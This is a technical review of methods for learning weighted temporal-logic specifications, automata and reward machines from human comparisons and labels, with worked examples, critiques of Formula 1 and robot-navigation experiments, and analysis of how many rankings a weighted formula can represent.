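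Structural pruning removes those negative values. Karagulle and colleagues illustrate it with the formula $\mathbf F_{[3,5]}(0\le x\le5)$ and a signal whose values at steps 3, 4 and 5 are −1, 4 and 2. The condition $0\le x\le5$ is the conjunction of $x\ge0$ and $5-x\ge0$.

| Step | $x$ | Score of $x\ge0$ | Score of $5-x\ge0$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
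| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The plain robustness is the largest of the three minima, 2. With weights $w_3,w_4,w_5$ on the steps and $u,v$ on the two conditions, the score is

$$\max\big\{w_3\min(-u,\,6v),\ \ w_4\min(4u,\,v),\ \ w_5\min(2u,\,3v)\big\}.$$

The pruning algorithm computes the plain score of every part of the formula, then works down from the top. At each operator, it deletes any part whose score differs in sign from the operator's score, then repeats this inside the remaining parts. Here the whole formula has a positive score and step 3 has a negative one, so the algorithm deletes step 3 and its weight $w_3$, leaving only parts with positive scores.

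The deletion cannot change the weighted score. A positive maximum has at least one positive argument, so a negative argument can never be the maximum, whatever the weights. A positive minimum has only positive arguments, so there is nothing to delete. For a violating trajectory, the roles of minimum and maximum swap. The method is safe because weights never affect signs. For the same reason, the algorithm needs to run only once per trajectory, before the learner knows any weights.

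The program can now take logarithms. Writing $W_4,W_5,U,V$ for the logarithms of the remaining weights, the logarithm of the score is

$$\max\big\{W_4+\min(U+\log4,\ V),\ \ W_5+\min(U+\log2,\ V+\log3)\big\}.$$

The logarithm is an increasing function, so it preserves every minimum and maximum and the order of the final scores. The numbers $\log2$, $\log3$ and $\log4$ come from the data, the capital letters are the new unknowns, and everything inside the minima and maxima is a sum. Pruning has to come before taking logarithms. Otherwise, the first term would require the logarithm of a negative number, and the method would work only for trajectories that satisfy every predicate at every relevant moment. In the cup example, the condition for A to win becomes $\log w_s-\log w_p>\log3$, which is linear in the logarithms of the weights.

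The values that remain after pruning a violating trajectory are all negative, so the program uses the logarithms of their absolute values and reverses the order. For C, only the person clause remains after pruning, with a score of $-0.1\,w_p$. If the plain robustness is exactly zero, the score is zero under all weights and gives no information about them. Because a score and its negative cannot both have logarithms, the formula may have negations only directly in front of predicates. Any STL formula can be rewritten in this form.

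The method also accepts rankings, since a ranking of $P$ trajectories amounts to $P(P-1)/2$ comparisons. Karagulle and colleagues also apply it to demonstrations, by maximising the sum of the demonstrated trajectories' scores. This fits less well, because if the demonstrations satisfy the formula, multiplying all the outermost weights by 10 multiplies the sum by 10, so there is no maximum unless the weights are limited. The sum of the original scores is also no longer linear after taking logarithms. The equivalence between the original and transformed problems is therefore convincing for objectives that depend only on order, such as the number of correctly ordered pairs, but less so for this sum.

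### Robot navigation and Formula 1

The navigation test uses almost the same map as an earlier test by Mehdipour and colleagues, who set the weights by hand. A robot starts in one corner of a 10-by-10 square, must visit region A or region B within ten seconds and then region C within the next ten, and must avoid an unsafe square in the middle. Mehdipour and colleagues could send the robot through either A or B by giving that region a weight of 2/3 and the other 1/3. Karagulle and colleagues instead drew ten random sets of weights, generated a trajectory from each, and grouped the trajectories into five pairs. They learned weights from one set of preferences over these pairs, from the same set with one answer flipped, and from the same set with all five answers reversed. The three learned formulas produced visibly different paths.

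They take this as evidence that the method is sensitive to small changes in preferences. That reading is generous, because the formula can have dozens of weights, counting one per time step, and five comparisons leave most of them undetermined. The solver returns one of the many weightings that satisfy all five answers, so some of the difference between the paths may come from that arbitrary choice. The test also had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether anyone would prefer the resulting paths.

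The Formula 1 test is more demanding because it uses real rankings and a held-out race. Karagulle and colleagues learned from the finishing orders of the Monza Grand Prix in 2021, 2022 and 2024 and tried to reproduce the order in 2025. They left out 2023, when a false start cut the race from 53 laps to 51. Their formula is a conjunction of five clauses:

- the car completes at least 0% of the race;
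- it starts in position 20 or better;
- it stays within 20 seconds of the car in front;
- its laps take at most 150 seconds, except when a safety car or yellow flag slows the field;
- its pit stops take at most 30 seconds.

They corrected the lap times for pit stops and for the weight of fuel, and rescaled all signals to lie between 0 and 1.

Some of these clauses are true of every car in a field of twenty, and none is a safety rule. The formula is a template for a scoring function, and the resulting ranking depends almost entirely on the weights. The test therefore shows how well weighted robustness can fit a ranking, but gives no evidence about safety.

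The solver started from the best of 10,000 random weightings and had four hours to improve on it. Karagulle and colleagues report the best solution it found in that time, and say they cannot guarantee that it is optimal under such a limit. So "optimal" in their title describes what the method can achieve in principle, and these weights may not be optimal. The baseline was random sampling with 1,000 draws, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. Accuracy is the share of pairs of cars ordered correctly, so guessing would score about 50%.

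The program raised accuracy by up to 5% over the weights it started from. On the 2025 race, excluding cars that did not start or finish, it scored 84.97% and sampling scored 84.8% (standard deviation 1.3 points). With those cars included, the program scored 81.05% and sampling scored 76.6% (standard deviation 9.7 points).

When non-finishers are excluded, the program leads by 0.17 points. This is less than the value of one pair, because the 18 finishers make 153 pairs, each worth about 0.65 points. When non-finishers are included, the program leads by about 4.5 points, which is less than half a standard deviation of the sampling results. So there is no good evidence that hours of exact optimisation predict a new race better than a brief random search does.

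The method can also overfit. If every lap has its own weight, the four clauses that span the whole race have more than 200 weights together. The training data contain several hundred pairs of cars, but these come from only three races, and one crash or badly timed safety car affects many pairs at once. A solver that maximises the number of correct pairs will use any spare weights to fit these chance events. Human answers carry the same risk, because the solver can fit the noise when a person answers a repeated question inconsistently.

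The usual remedy is to penalise extreme weights or to reward a wide margin between the preferred and rejected trajectories. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that they need a linear objective, which rules out some such penalties. A linear reward for margin would still be possible, and the 5% separation in the earlier driving study was a crude step towards this.

They also use the learned weights to order the clauses by importance. Without the non-finishers, starting position came first and completing the race came last. With them, lap times came first and completion second, as one would expect if the weights reflect what decides a race. But the formula combines all five clauses with a minimum, under which a larger weight can make a satisfied clause matter less, so this order means little unless one knows whether large or small weights count as important. The weights also depend on units.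 If shelf clearance were measured in centimetres instead of metres, the shelf weight would have to shrink a hundredfold to produce the same ranking. Rescaling all the signals to a common range, as in the Formula 1 test, makes the weights easier to compare, but they then depend on which cars set the ends of that range.

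## Which rankings a weighted formula can represent

A search for weights can only succeed fully if some weights reproduce the person's ranking. Often none do, even for the cup robot. If only the person and shelf clauses have weights, the ranking depends on the ratio $w_s/w_p$ alone. As that ratio grows, trajectories A, B and the compromise D pass through four orders:

| $w_s/w_p$ | Ranking, best first |
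|---|---|
| below 2 | B, D, A |
| 2 to 3 | D, B, A |
| 3 to 5 | D, A, B |
| above 5 | A, D, B |

Three trajectories have six possible orders, and the weighted formula cannot represent the two that put D last. A person who wants plenty of room on one side or the other, and dislikes a compromise between them, could rank D last without contradicting themselves.

### Rank-realizability and rank-capacity

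In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle and colleagues call a formula rank-realizable over a set of $d$ trajectories if a suitable choice of positive weights can produce any of the $d!$ rankings without ties. The formula's rank-capacity is the size of the largest set over which it is rank-realizable.

The cup formula with clause weights is rank-realizable over A and B but not over A, B and D. As the ratio of the weights grows, any two trajectories swap places at most once. Three trajectories form three pairs, so there are at most three swaps. The formula can therefore produce at most four of the six possible orders, which limits its capacity to 2.

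Capacity describes the most favourable set, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the formula can represent every ranking of the trajectories a person actually sees. If a set of $d$ trajectories includes both rule-abiding and rule-breaking ones, some of the $d!$ rankings are impossible, because changing the weights never changes the sign of a trajectory's robustness. With $m$ trajectories of positive robustness and $n$ of negative robustness, at most $m!\,n!$ rankings are possible.

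Rank-capacity resembles the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of flexibility in learning theory. The VC-dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. Unlike labels, the comparisons behind a ranking depend on one another. Three pairwise comparisons among three trajectories have eight possible sets of answers, but two are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no score can match. Karagulle and colleagues conclude that results about VC-dimension do not carry over to rank-capacity.

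There is a partial link if one counts questions instead of trajectories, as *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) does for economists' theories of choice. If a chain of questions compares the first trajectory with the second, the second with the third, and so on, the answers can never form a cycle. A formula with rank-capacity $d$ can therefore fit every possible set of answers to some chain of $d-1$ questions. In Basu and Echenique's terms, no answers to those questions could falsify the formula.

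### Four signals and two copies of a formula

Karagulle and colleagues' main example uses the formula "$x\ge0$ and $y\ge0$", with score $\min(w_1x,\,w_2y)$, and four signals:

$$s_1=(8,\tfrac18),\quad s_2=(2,\tfrac12),\quad s_3=(\tfrac12,2),\quad s_4=(\tfrac18,8).$$

They report that 7 of the 24 rankings are reachable. Four signals form six pairs, and each pair can swap order only once, so no set of four signals could produce more than seven rankings here. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) uses the same kind of counting for scores that are weighted sums, and calls the weighting at which two items swap an "ordering exchange".

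For these particular signals, however, the correct count is six. The pairs $s_1,s_4$ and $s_2,s_3$ both swap at $w_1/w_2=1$, so one ranking drops out:

| $w_1/w_2$ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| below 1/16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 1/4 to 1 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 1 to 4 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| 4 to 16 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| above 16 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The published list omits the ranking 3, 2, 4, 1 and includes two rankings that no weights produce. Changing the $x$ value of $s_4$ from 1/8 to 1/10 separates the two swaps and gives seven rankings. Despite the error, the example still shows that most rankings cannot be produced by any choice of weights.

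Joining the formula to itself with "or" makes all 24 reachable. The new formula accepts exactly the same signals, but each copy has its own weights and the score is the higher of the two copies' scores. Suppose the first copy has weights 5.6 on $x$ and 0.15 on $y$, and the second has 0.25 and 7.2:

| Signal | First copy | Second copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $s_2$ | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
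| $s_3$ | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| $s_4$ | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.7 |

The two extreme signals now come first, which a single copy cannot achieve. Each score also depends on a different weight. If the four weights are $8a$, $b/2$, $c/2$ and $8d$, then $s_4$ scores $a$, $s_3$ scores $b$, $s_2$ scores $c$ and $s_1$ scores $d$, for any values between 1/4 and 1. Putting those four values in any order puts the signals in that order. (The paper allows values down to 1/8, but below 1/4 a different predicate can set the score.)

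Joining the copies with "and" achieves nothing. The score becomes a minimum of four terms, two with $x$ and two with $y$, and in each pair only the smaller weight matters:

$$\min(ax,\,by,\,cx,\,dy)=\min\big(\min(a,c)\,x,\ \min(b,d)\,y\big).$$

This is the original score again, with one free ratio.

The same trick helps with the cup robot. We can join its formula to itself with "or", giving the first copy a person weight of 1 and a shelf weight of 8, and the second copy a weight of 3 for both. B then scores 0.9, A scores 0.8 and D scores 0.5. The first copy gives higher scores for room around the person and the second for room at the shelf, so D scores only moderately well on either.

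### Base weights and critical paths

To analyse larger formulas, Karagulle and colleagues multiply all the weights on the path from the outermost operator down to one predicate at one time step. They call this product the base weight of that predicate at that time step. The weighted score then consists of nested minima and maxima over terms, each of which is a base weight times the corresponding predicate value.

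One of these terms determines the final score. The path from its predicate to the outermost operator is the trajectory's critical path. Every minimum and maximum along this path selects that term. In the table above, the critical predicates are $y$ in the second copy for $s_1$, $x$ in the second copy for $s_2$, $y$ in the first copy for $s_3$ and $x$ in the first copy for $s_4$.

Their sufficient condition for rank-realizability generalises this pattern. Some weights must exist for which:

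- every trajectory scores exactly 1;
- each trajectory has only one critical path;
- no two trajectories share a critical predicate and time step;
- the base weights are products of actual operator weights.

From that tie, one would slightly raise or lower each trajectory's own base weight. Small enough changes don't alter any of the critical paths, so they can put the scores in any order.

The argument has a gap, because base weights built from shared operator weights cannot always move separately. Consider "at steps 0 and 1, $x\ge0$ and $y\ge0$", with weights $w_0,w_1$ on the steps and $u,v$ on the conditions. Whatever the weights,

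$$(w_0u)(w_1v)=(w_0v)(w_1u).$$

Suppose four trajectories each have a single value of 1, in a different place, and 2 everywhere else. With every weight set to 1, all four conditions hold. But the trajectory with its 1 at $x$, step 0, and the one with its 1 at $y$, step 1, can never both outrank the other two, because the left-hand product would have to exceed the right-hand one. A sound certificate also requires checking that the critical base weights can vary independently, which is a routine test of linear independence after taking logarithms.

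### The mixed-integer check

A mixed-integer program can search for such a tie. For each trajectory and each part of the formula, two binary variables record whether the score is at most 1 and whether it is at least 1. At an "and", every part must score at least 1 and exactly one part may score at most 1. At an "or", every part must score at most 1 and exactly one part may score at least 1. A predicate is critical when both its variables are 1, and each predicate at each time step can be critical for at most one trajectory. All other terms must differ from 1 by at least a margin $\varepsilon$, which the program maximises. Pruning and logarithms keep the constraints linear, as in the exact solver for fitting weights.

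A positive margin certifies rank-realizability, subject to the independence check. If the program finds no solution, rank-realizability remains undetermined, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The complete alternative is to check each of the $d!$ rankings separately.

Karagulle and colleagues bound the capacity from below by treating the trajectories as unknowns too and looking for the largest $d$ that works. Under their condition, $d$ cannot exceed the number of (predicate, time step) pairs. They use an approximation to find candidate trajectories when two predicates constrain the same measurement, such as $x\ge3$ and $x\le6$, and then run the fixed-set check on those trajectories.

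The researchers tested both programs on the same navigation task as the exact solver. The fixed-set program had no solution for 12 trajectories generated from random weights, which the researchers attribute to several trajectories being nearly identical. This result does not prove that any ranking is impossible to represent. Checking by enumeration would involve about 479 million rankings.

The capacity program, by contrast, gave a lower bound of 45, the largest size for which it returned an answer within an hour. This bound relies on the same sufficient condition, so it also needs the independence check. The 45 trajectories do not have to obey the robot's dynamics either, so a real robot may be unable to follow them.

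Their other experiment compared formulas with the same meaning. Let $\psi$ stand for "$x\ge0$ or $y\ge0$":

| Formula | Predicates | Capacity found |
|---|---|---|
| $\psi$ | 2 | 2 |
| $\psi\vee\psi$ | 4 | 2 |
| $\psi\wedge\psi$ | 4 | 4 |
| $(\psi\vee\psi)\wedge(\psi\vee\psi)$ | 8 | 4 |
| $(\psi\wedge\psi)\wedge(\psi\wedge\psi)$ | 8 | 8 |
| two copies of the fourth formula, joined by "or" | 16 | 6 |

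These are lower bounds, so the 6 may be an underestimate. The first four rows show the reverse of the four-signal example. Since $\psi$ is an "or", a second copy helps only if "and" joins it to the first. When $\psi$ has to hold at every step of an interval, the formula contains both a minimum and a maximum, and adding a second copy with either connective doubled the capacity found. Karagulle and colleagues have no general rule for when rewriting helps.

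### Telling a limited formula from careless answers

When no weights fit a person's comparisons, the person may therefore be consistent and the formula inadequate. In the driving studies by Karagulle and colleagues, the weights found by random sampling did not fit about seven of the 35 training answers for the stop sign and about three for the pedestrian crossing. Some of these answers may be respondents' mistakes, some may be beyond what the formula can represent, and others may remain unexplained because 1,000 random draws can miss weights that would fit.

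An exact solver rules out the last possibility. For a single person, it only has to find weights that satisfy that person's comparisons or prove that none exist. It doesn't have to establish rank-realizability, which concerns every conceivable ranking.

It also helps to check the answers for cycles, such as preferring trajectory A to B, B to C, and C to A. No formula can fit a cycle, however many clauses it has. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of label positions on maps, lists incompetence, lapses of attention and items that are too alike as possible causes. Cycles cannot be detected if no trajectory appears in more than one question.

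Repeated questions are more informative. If someone slips at random on one answer in ten, they will make the same slip twice on a given question only one time in a hundred. If they give the same answer both times and the formula still cannot fit it, that suggests a problem with the formula. The two trajectories must switch sides on the screen between repetitions, because otherwise a habit of choosing the left one could look like a preference. Some inconsistency is normal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who compared the same chatbot answers three days apart agreed with themselves 68% of the time. The repeated stop-sign questions in the driving study would have allowed this test on individual answers.

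No weights or number of copies can fit a stable preference for a trajectory whose margins are smaller in every clause at every moment, because every minimum, maximum and positive weight keeps the smaller margins smaller. The person must care about something the formula omits, such as speed or noise. If each trajectory in a stable conflict is better on some margin, as with A, B and D, rewriting the formula may be enough.

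Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, approached the same problem statistically. Their robot arm estimates both the person's objective and how closely the person's input follows each objective it considers. If someone keeps pushing a cup towards the table and no objective mentions the table, the estimate of fit is low for all of them. Low estimates indicate a poor fit but not its cause, since a careless person would also produce them. Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set of objectives makes a missing objective easier to mistake for slight noise, and that only much more input can separate the two.

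### The price of extra expressive power

Rewriting a formula as several copies of itself never changes which trajectories it accepts, so the safety guarantee still holds. Adding a new clause may reject trajectories that the original formula accepted, unless the clause's threshold is loose enough for all of them to pass.

Copies make overfitting easy. With one copy of the cup formula per trajectory, joined by "or", a learner can produce any ranking of trajectories like A, B and D, where each beats each of the others on some margin. It sets the weights in each copy to the reciprocals of one trajectory's margins, so that trajectory scores 1 on its own copy and the others score less. It can then put the trajectories in any order by slightly changing the outer weights. The formula now works as a lookup table that fits all answers about these trajectories equally easily, including mistaken ones.

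Basu and Echenique found a similar contrast among theories of choice under uncertainty. With ten possible states of the world, any set of 11 questions has some combination of answers that would contradict expected utility theory. No number of questions guarantees this for a theory that scores each option by its worst expected value over a set of probability distributions.

A formula with fewer clauses can still overfit. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, also fitted their Formula 1 formula without its lap-time clause. With non-finishers included, the shorter formula ordered 90.2% of the training pairs correctly but only 64.7% of the pairs in the 2025 race. Without the lap-time information, the other weights had fitted accidents of the earlier races. The natural test of any change to a formula is its accuracy on comparisons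 held back from the fitting. A clause that captures a real concern should improve that accuracy, while a duplicate clause that has only fitted mistakes in the training comparisons should not.

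## Learning automata and orderings of goals from comparisons

Adjusting weights only helps if someone has already written the right formula. In the grid world with lava, water and recharging tiles, the known rules might require a robot to avoid lava and reach a yellow tile, but not to dry off on a brown tile after touching blue water. Reweighting these rules can't add the missing one, so the learner has to search over whole task structures. The methods below search over finite-state machines, whose states can store facts such as "wet since the last visit to a brown tile".

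### When a comparison separates two candidates

Shah and colleagues call a person's preferences membership-respecting if the person never prefers a rejected trajectory to an accepted one. Under this assumption, how much a learner can infer from a comparison depends on how the candidate rules overlap.

Suppose one candidate is "if wet, visit brown before yellow" and another is "always visit brown before yellow". The trace *yellow* satisfies only the first, and the trace *brown, blue, yellow* satisfies only the second, because the robot recharges while wet. If the person prefers *yellow*, that rules out the second candidate, and if they prefer the other trace, that rules out the first. If they find the traces equally good, that rules out both candidates, because each accepts only one of the traces. Only the answer "I can't compare them" rules out neither. The same holds for any two candidates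 that each accept a trace the other rejects.

Now replace the second candidate with "never touch water". This rule is stricter than the drying rule, so it accepts nothing that the drying rule rejects, and no such pair of traces exists. The candidates disagree about traces like *blue, brown, yellow*. Someone who accepts that trace may still prefer plain *yellow* because it is shorter. Someone who rejects it may still prefer it to *blue, yellow*, where the robot never dries off at all. Both people could therefore give the same ranking:

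$$\textit{yellow}\ \succ\ \textit{blue, brown, yellow}\ \succ\ \textit{blue, yellow}.$$

No comparison among these traces can tell the two people apart, but one label on the middle trace can.

Comparisons alone may never fix the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable trajectories. A strict ranking of seven trajectories leaves eight places for the boundary, counting the cases where all or none are acceptable. Repeating the comparisons does not rule out any of these places, but labelling three trajectories as acceptable or unacceptable is enough to find the right one, if the learner starts in the middle of the ranking and halves the remaining range each time.

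### Finding the smallest automaton that fits

There are infinitely many automata, so Shah and colleagues look for one with as few states as possible. They extend an existing method that turns the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which is a set of constraints on true-or-false variables. A solver either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that none exist.

The method arranges the traces in a tree, so that traces with the same beginning share a branch. It assigns each node to one of the automaton's $k$ states. If two nodes share a state, their children on the same next step must too, because the automaton is deterministic. The variable $x_{v,i}$ is true if trace $v$ ends in state $i$, and $z_i$ is true if state $i$ accepts. If $v$ has a positive label, $z_i$ must be true for the state where $v$ ends, and if it has a negative label, $z_i$ must be false.

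For a comparison in which the person prefers $v$ to $w$, the new constraint is

$$(x_{w,j}\wedge x_{v,i})\Rightarrow(z_j\Rightarrow z_i)\qquad\text{for all states } i,j.$$

In words, if the automaton accepts the less preferred trace, it must also accept the preferred one. With three states, a comparison adds nine such constraints, three of which are trivial because $i=j$. An answer of "equally good" adds these constraints in both directions, and "can't compare" adds none.

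An automaton that accepts everything fits any set of comparisons, so without labels or counterexamples this search would stop at a single state.

### Choosing between a label and a comparison

Shah and colleagues give each label a weight $a$ and each comparison a weight $b$, and try to keep the total low. In each round, the learner takes two surviving candidates and a few traces on which they disagree. From these traces it picks the label question and the comparison question that would each leave the fewest candidates in the worst case, then decides which of the two to ask.

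It treats this decision as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it has to learn. Two advisers, which are simple scoring rules, recommend a question. The pessimistic adviser uses the worst possible answer, except that it ignores "can't compare", since that answer never eliminates anything. The historical adviser uses the average result of earlier questions of each type, so it turns against comparisons if the person keeps saying that trajectories are incomparable. A standard algorithm called EXP4 shifts trust towards whichever adviser has done better. Both advisers try to minimise the loss

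$$\text{loss}=\frac{c}{\max(a,b)}\cdot\frac{\text{candidates left after the answer}}{\text{candidates before it}},$$

where $c$ is the cost of the question asked.

EXP4 guarantees that the learner does not do much worse than the better adviser, but only as measured by this loss, which may not reflect the total cost well. Suppose a label costs 4 and a comparison costs 1. A label that halves the candidates has a loss of $1\times0.5=0.5$. A comparison that eliminates nothing has a loss of $0.25\times1=0.25$, so the useless question has the lower loss. The learner chooses at random in proportion to the advice, so it eventually asks for labels, but it may request many wasteful comparisons first.

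Shah and colleagues tested the method on the drying rule, giving the robot the rule about lava and recharging in advance. The teacher was a program that knew the correct automaton, answered from a random membership-respecting order with about a tenth of the pairs incomparable, and supplied a counterexample whenever the learner proposed a wrong automaton. With the comparison cost fixed at 1, the learner requested fewer labels each time the label cost doubled, and requested an average of 2.03 extra comparisons per label removed. A version of L\*, the classic algorithm for learning automata, needed 11 labels. The new method needed fewer than 11 once the label cost reached four times the comparison cost, though it asked more questions in total. In a separate test with two unknown thresholds, a maximum travel time and a minimum distance to another car, the learner requested about 2.4 extra comparisons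 per label removed.

The exchange rate was much worse on some of the Tomita languages, a benchmark of seven small automata. The table gives averages over 20 trials when a label has weight 8 and a comparison has weight 1. The last two columns multiply the published counts by these weights.

| Language | Labels, if only labels | Labels, if both | Comparisons, if both | Cost, only labels | Cost, both |
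|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

Comparisons lowered the total cost on five languages and raised it on the two that needed the most labels. On language 4, the learner used more than eight comparisons for each label it saved. When Shah and colleagues enlarged that language to six states, the learner needed 23.6 labels and 218.6 comparisons at the same costs, which is more than most people would answer for such a small task.

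### Contradictory answers

A person can contradict the learner's assumptions by preferring trajectories in a cycle (A to B, B to C and C to A), or by preferring a trajectory they labelled unacceptable to one they labelled acceptable. The SAT solver detects the second kind of contradiction. When it finds no solution, it can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of answers that cannot all be true. The learner can drop these answers or ask the person to correct them.

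The SAT constraints alone miss some cycles, because they only require all the trajectories in a cycle to get the same verdict, which the solver can easily satisfy. Shah and colleagues therefore also describe a check on the preference order itself. In their experiment with language 6, the learner dropped the answers in each core, and the number of questions it needed grew with the error rate.

An unsatisfiable core shows that at least one answer in a set is wrong but not which one, so the learner may discard correct answers too. Other mistakes cause no contradiction. If the person mislabels a trace and no other answer conflicts with that label, some larger automaton will fit it exactly. Shah and colleagues suggest asking redundant questions at the end to catch such errors.

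### Do people compare more reliably than they label?

The case for replacing one accept-or-reject label with two comparisons depends on how well people answer each kind of question. Shah and colleagues cite three studies in favour of comparisons, but none of them tested accept-or-reject labels.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, called preference queries "comparatively more accurate but less informative than demonstrations". Shah and colleagues repeat the sentence with "membership queries" in place of "demonstrations". In the 2019 study, 15 people trained a robot arm and rated a system that used both demonstrations and comparisons above one that used only demonstrations. This is weak evidence about membership queries, because answering yes or no is much easier than steering a robot arm by remote control.

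The other two studies compared relative judgements with rating scales. In *Beyond Likert ratings*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2021) had 73 children and 72 adults judge how trustworthy 30 faces looked. Some rated each face from 1 to 5, and others picked the most and least trustworthy of five faces at a time. Those who picked were individually more consistent between sessions. Averaged over the group, however, the adults' ratings were slightly more reliable than their picks (0.98 against 0.95, where 1 is perfect). In *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment*, readers judged the sharpness of ten blurred versions of one chest X-ray. Their comparisons agreed perfectly with the true sharpness (a score of 1.0), while ratings on a 10-point scale scored 0.83. When the researchers kept only the order of the ratings, the score rose to 0.99. The readers could evidently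 tell which image was sharper with either method, and had trouble only with placing each image on the scale.

Later studies also favor comparisons. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, agreement among six observers rose from 0.665 with a 5-point scale to 0.785 with comparisons. The scans varied widely in quality, and the confidence intervals overlap. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were faster and agreed more with each other when they compared. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) found that mental effort and perceived usability differ significantly between types of feedback, so the costs $a$ and $b$ should probably come from measurements of real users.

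All this makes it fairly credible that people compare more consistently than they rate. It is less clear that they compare more accurately than they label, since a yes-or-no label requires only one threshold rather than a whole scale. Even if they do, replacing one label with two comparisons reduces the expected number of mistakes only if people get comparisons wrong less than half as often as labels.

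The algorithms in this section treat "equally good" as an exact equality and draw strong conclusions from it. Ties deserve particular suspicion, though, because a tie may often mean that the person did not look closely or could not decide. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators declared between 0% and 25.7% of pairs tied, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

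### Learning a reward machine with REMAP

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads which propositions hold at each step and emits a reward, which can therefore depend on what happened earlier. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, learn such machines with an algorithm called REMAP. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Learning reward machines through preference queries over sequences*.)

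REMAP adapts L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* keeps a table whose rows are beginnings of sequences and whose columns are endings. Each entry records the teacher's label for that beginning followed by that ending. If two beginnings have identical rows, L\* treats them as leading to the same state. It adds rows and columns until every possible next step leads to a known row and beginnings with identical rows still have identical rows after the same next step. It then submits the resulting automaton as an equivalence query.

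REMAP fills the table with variables because a comparison doesn't provide a numeric value. If the teacher says that two sequences are equally good, REMAP merges their variables, and if the teacher prefers one, it records an inequality. REMAP can compare rows without any numbers, and this is enough to find the states. A constraint solver then assigns each variable a number from a list of possible values known in advance, so that all the inequalities hold.

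For an invented example, suppose that a sequence is worth 1 once the robot has collected coffee and then reached a desk, and 0 before that. REMAP first compares the empty sequence, *coffee* and *desk*. All three are equally good, so it proposes a machine with one state and, say, the value 0. The teacher returns the counterexample *coffee, desk*, with its correct value of 1. REMAP adds this sequence and its beginnings to the table. Now the empty sequence and *coffee* have the same value, but adding *desk* to each gives different values. REMAP therefore adds a column for *desk*:

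| Beginning | Nothing added | *desk* added |
|---|---|---|
| empty | $u$ | $u$ |
| *coffee* | $u$ | $v$ |
| *coffee, desk* | $v$ | $v$ |

The three rows all differ, so the machine has three states: no coffee yet, carrying coffee, and delivered. The teacher prefers sequences worth $v$ to those worth $u$. The counterexample set $v=1$, and the only possible values are 0 and 1, so $u$ must be 0. The finished table covers 11 different sequences, including the one-step continuations that REMAP has to check.

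Hsiung and colleagues proved that REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine if the teacher answers consistently and every counterexample comes with its correct value. To learn a machine with $n$ states and $V$ possible values, REMAP proposes at most $n+V-1$ machines, a limit of four in the coffee example. If the longest counterexample has $m$ steps, the number of comparisons grows no faster than $mn^2\ln(mn^2)$.

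The proof of termination relies on the counterexamples. Each one either reveals the value of another variable or shows that the machine must have more states, and each of these can happen only finitely many times. From comparisons alone, the learner could order the states but could not, in general, determine their values.

With a human teacher, tests on random sequences would have to replace exact equivalence queries. To be 95% sure that the final machine is wrong on at most 5% of sequences, the teacher must check

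$$\left\lceil\frac{1}{0.05}\left(\ln\frac{1}{0.05}+k\ln2\right)\right\rceil$$

sequences for the $k$th proposal. That is 74 for the first proposal and 116 for the fourth, or 380 in all if the coffee example needed all four. For each one, the teacher has to know whether the machine's value is right. REMAP therefore removes absolute judgements from the table and brings them back in the tests.

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks in two grid worlds, OfficeWorld and CraftWorld, where an agent delivers objects or gathers materials and builds things in order. A program acted as the teacher. With exact checks, REMAP recovered the correct machine every time, as the theorem guarantees. With random tests, its success rate approached 100% as the number of samples grew, and agents trained on the learned rewards did about as well as those trained on the true ones.

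For a table of $N$ sequences, REMAP needed about $0.21\,N\ln N$ comparisons, where L\* would need $N$ labels. This fitted curve gives about 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 sequences and 19,500 for 10,000, or roughly 1.5 to 2 comparisons per label. That rate is close to the one in the robot task of Shah and colleagues, but the totals are far more than a person could answer. The totals also rise quickly with the number of propositions, since five propositions already allow 32 different steps. The theory does not cover inconsistent answers, which Hsiung and colleagues leave to future work. A single mistaken answer of "equally good" would merge two variables that should stay separate.

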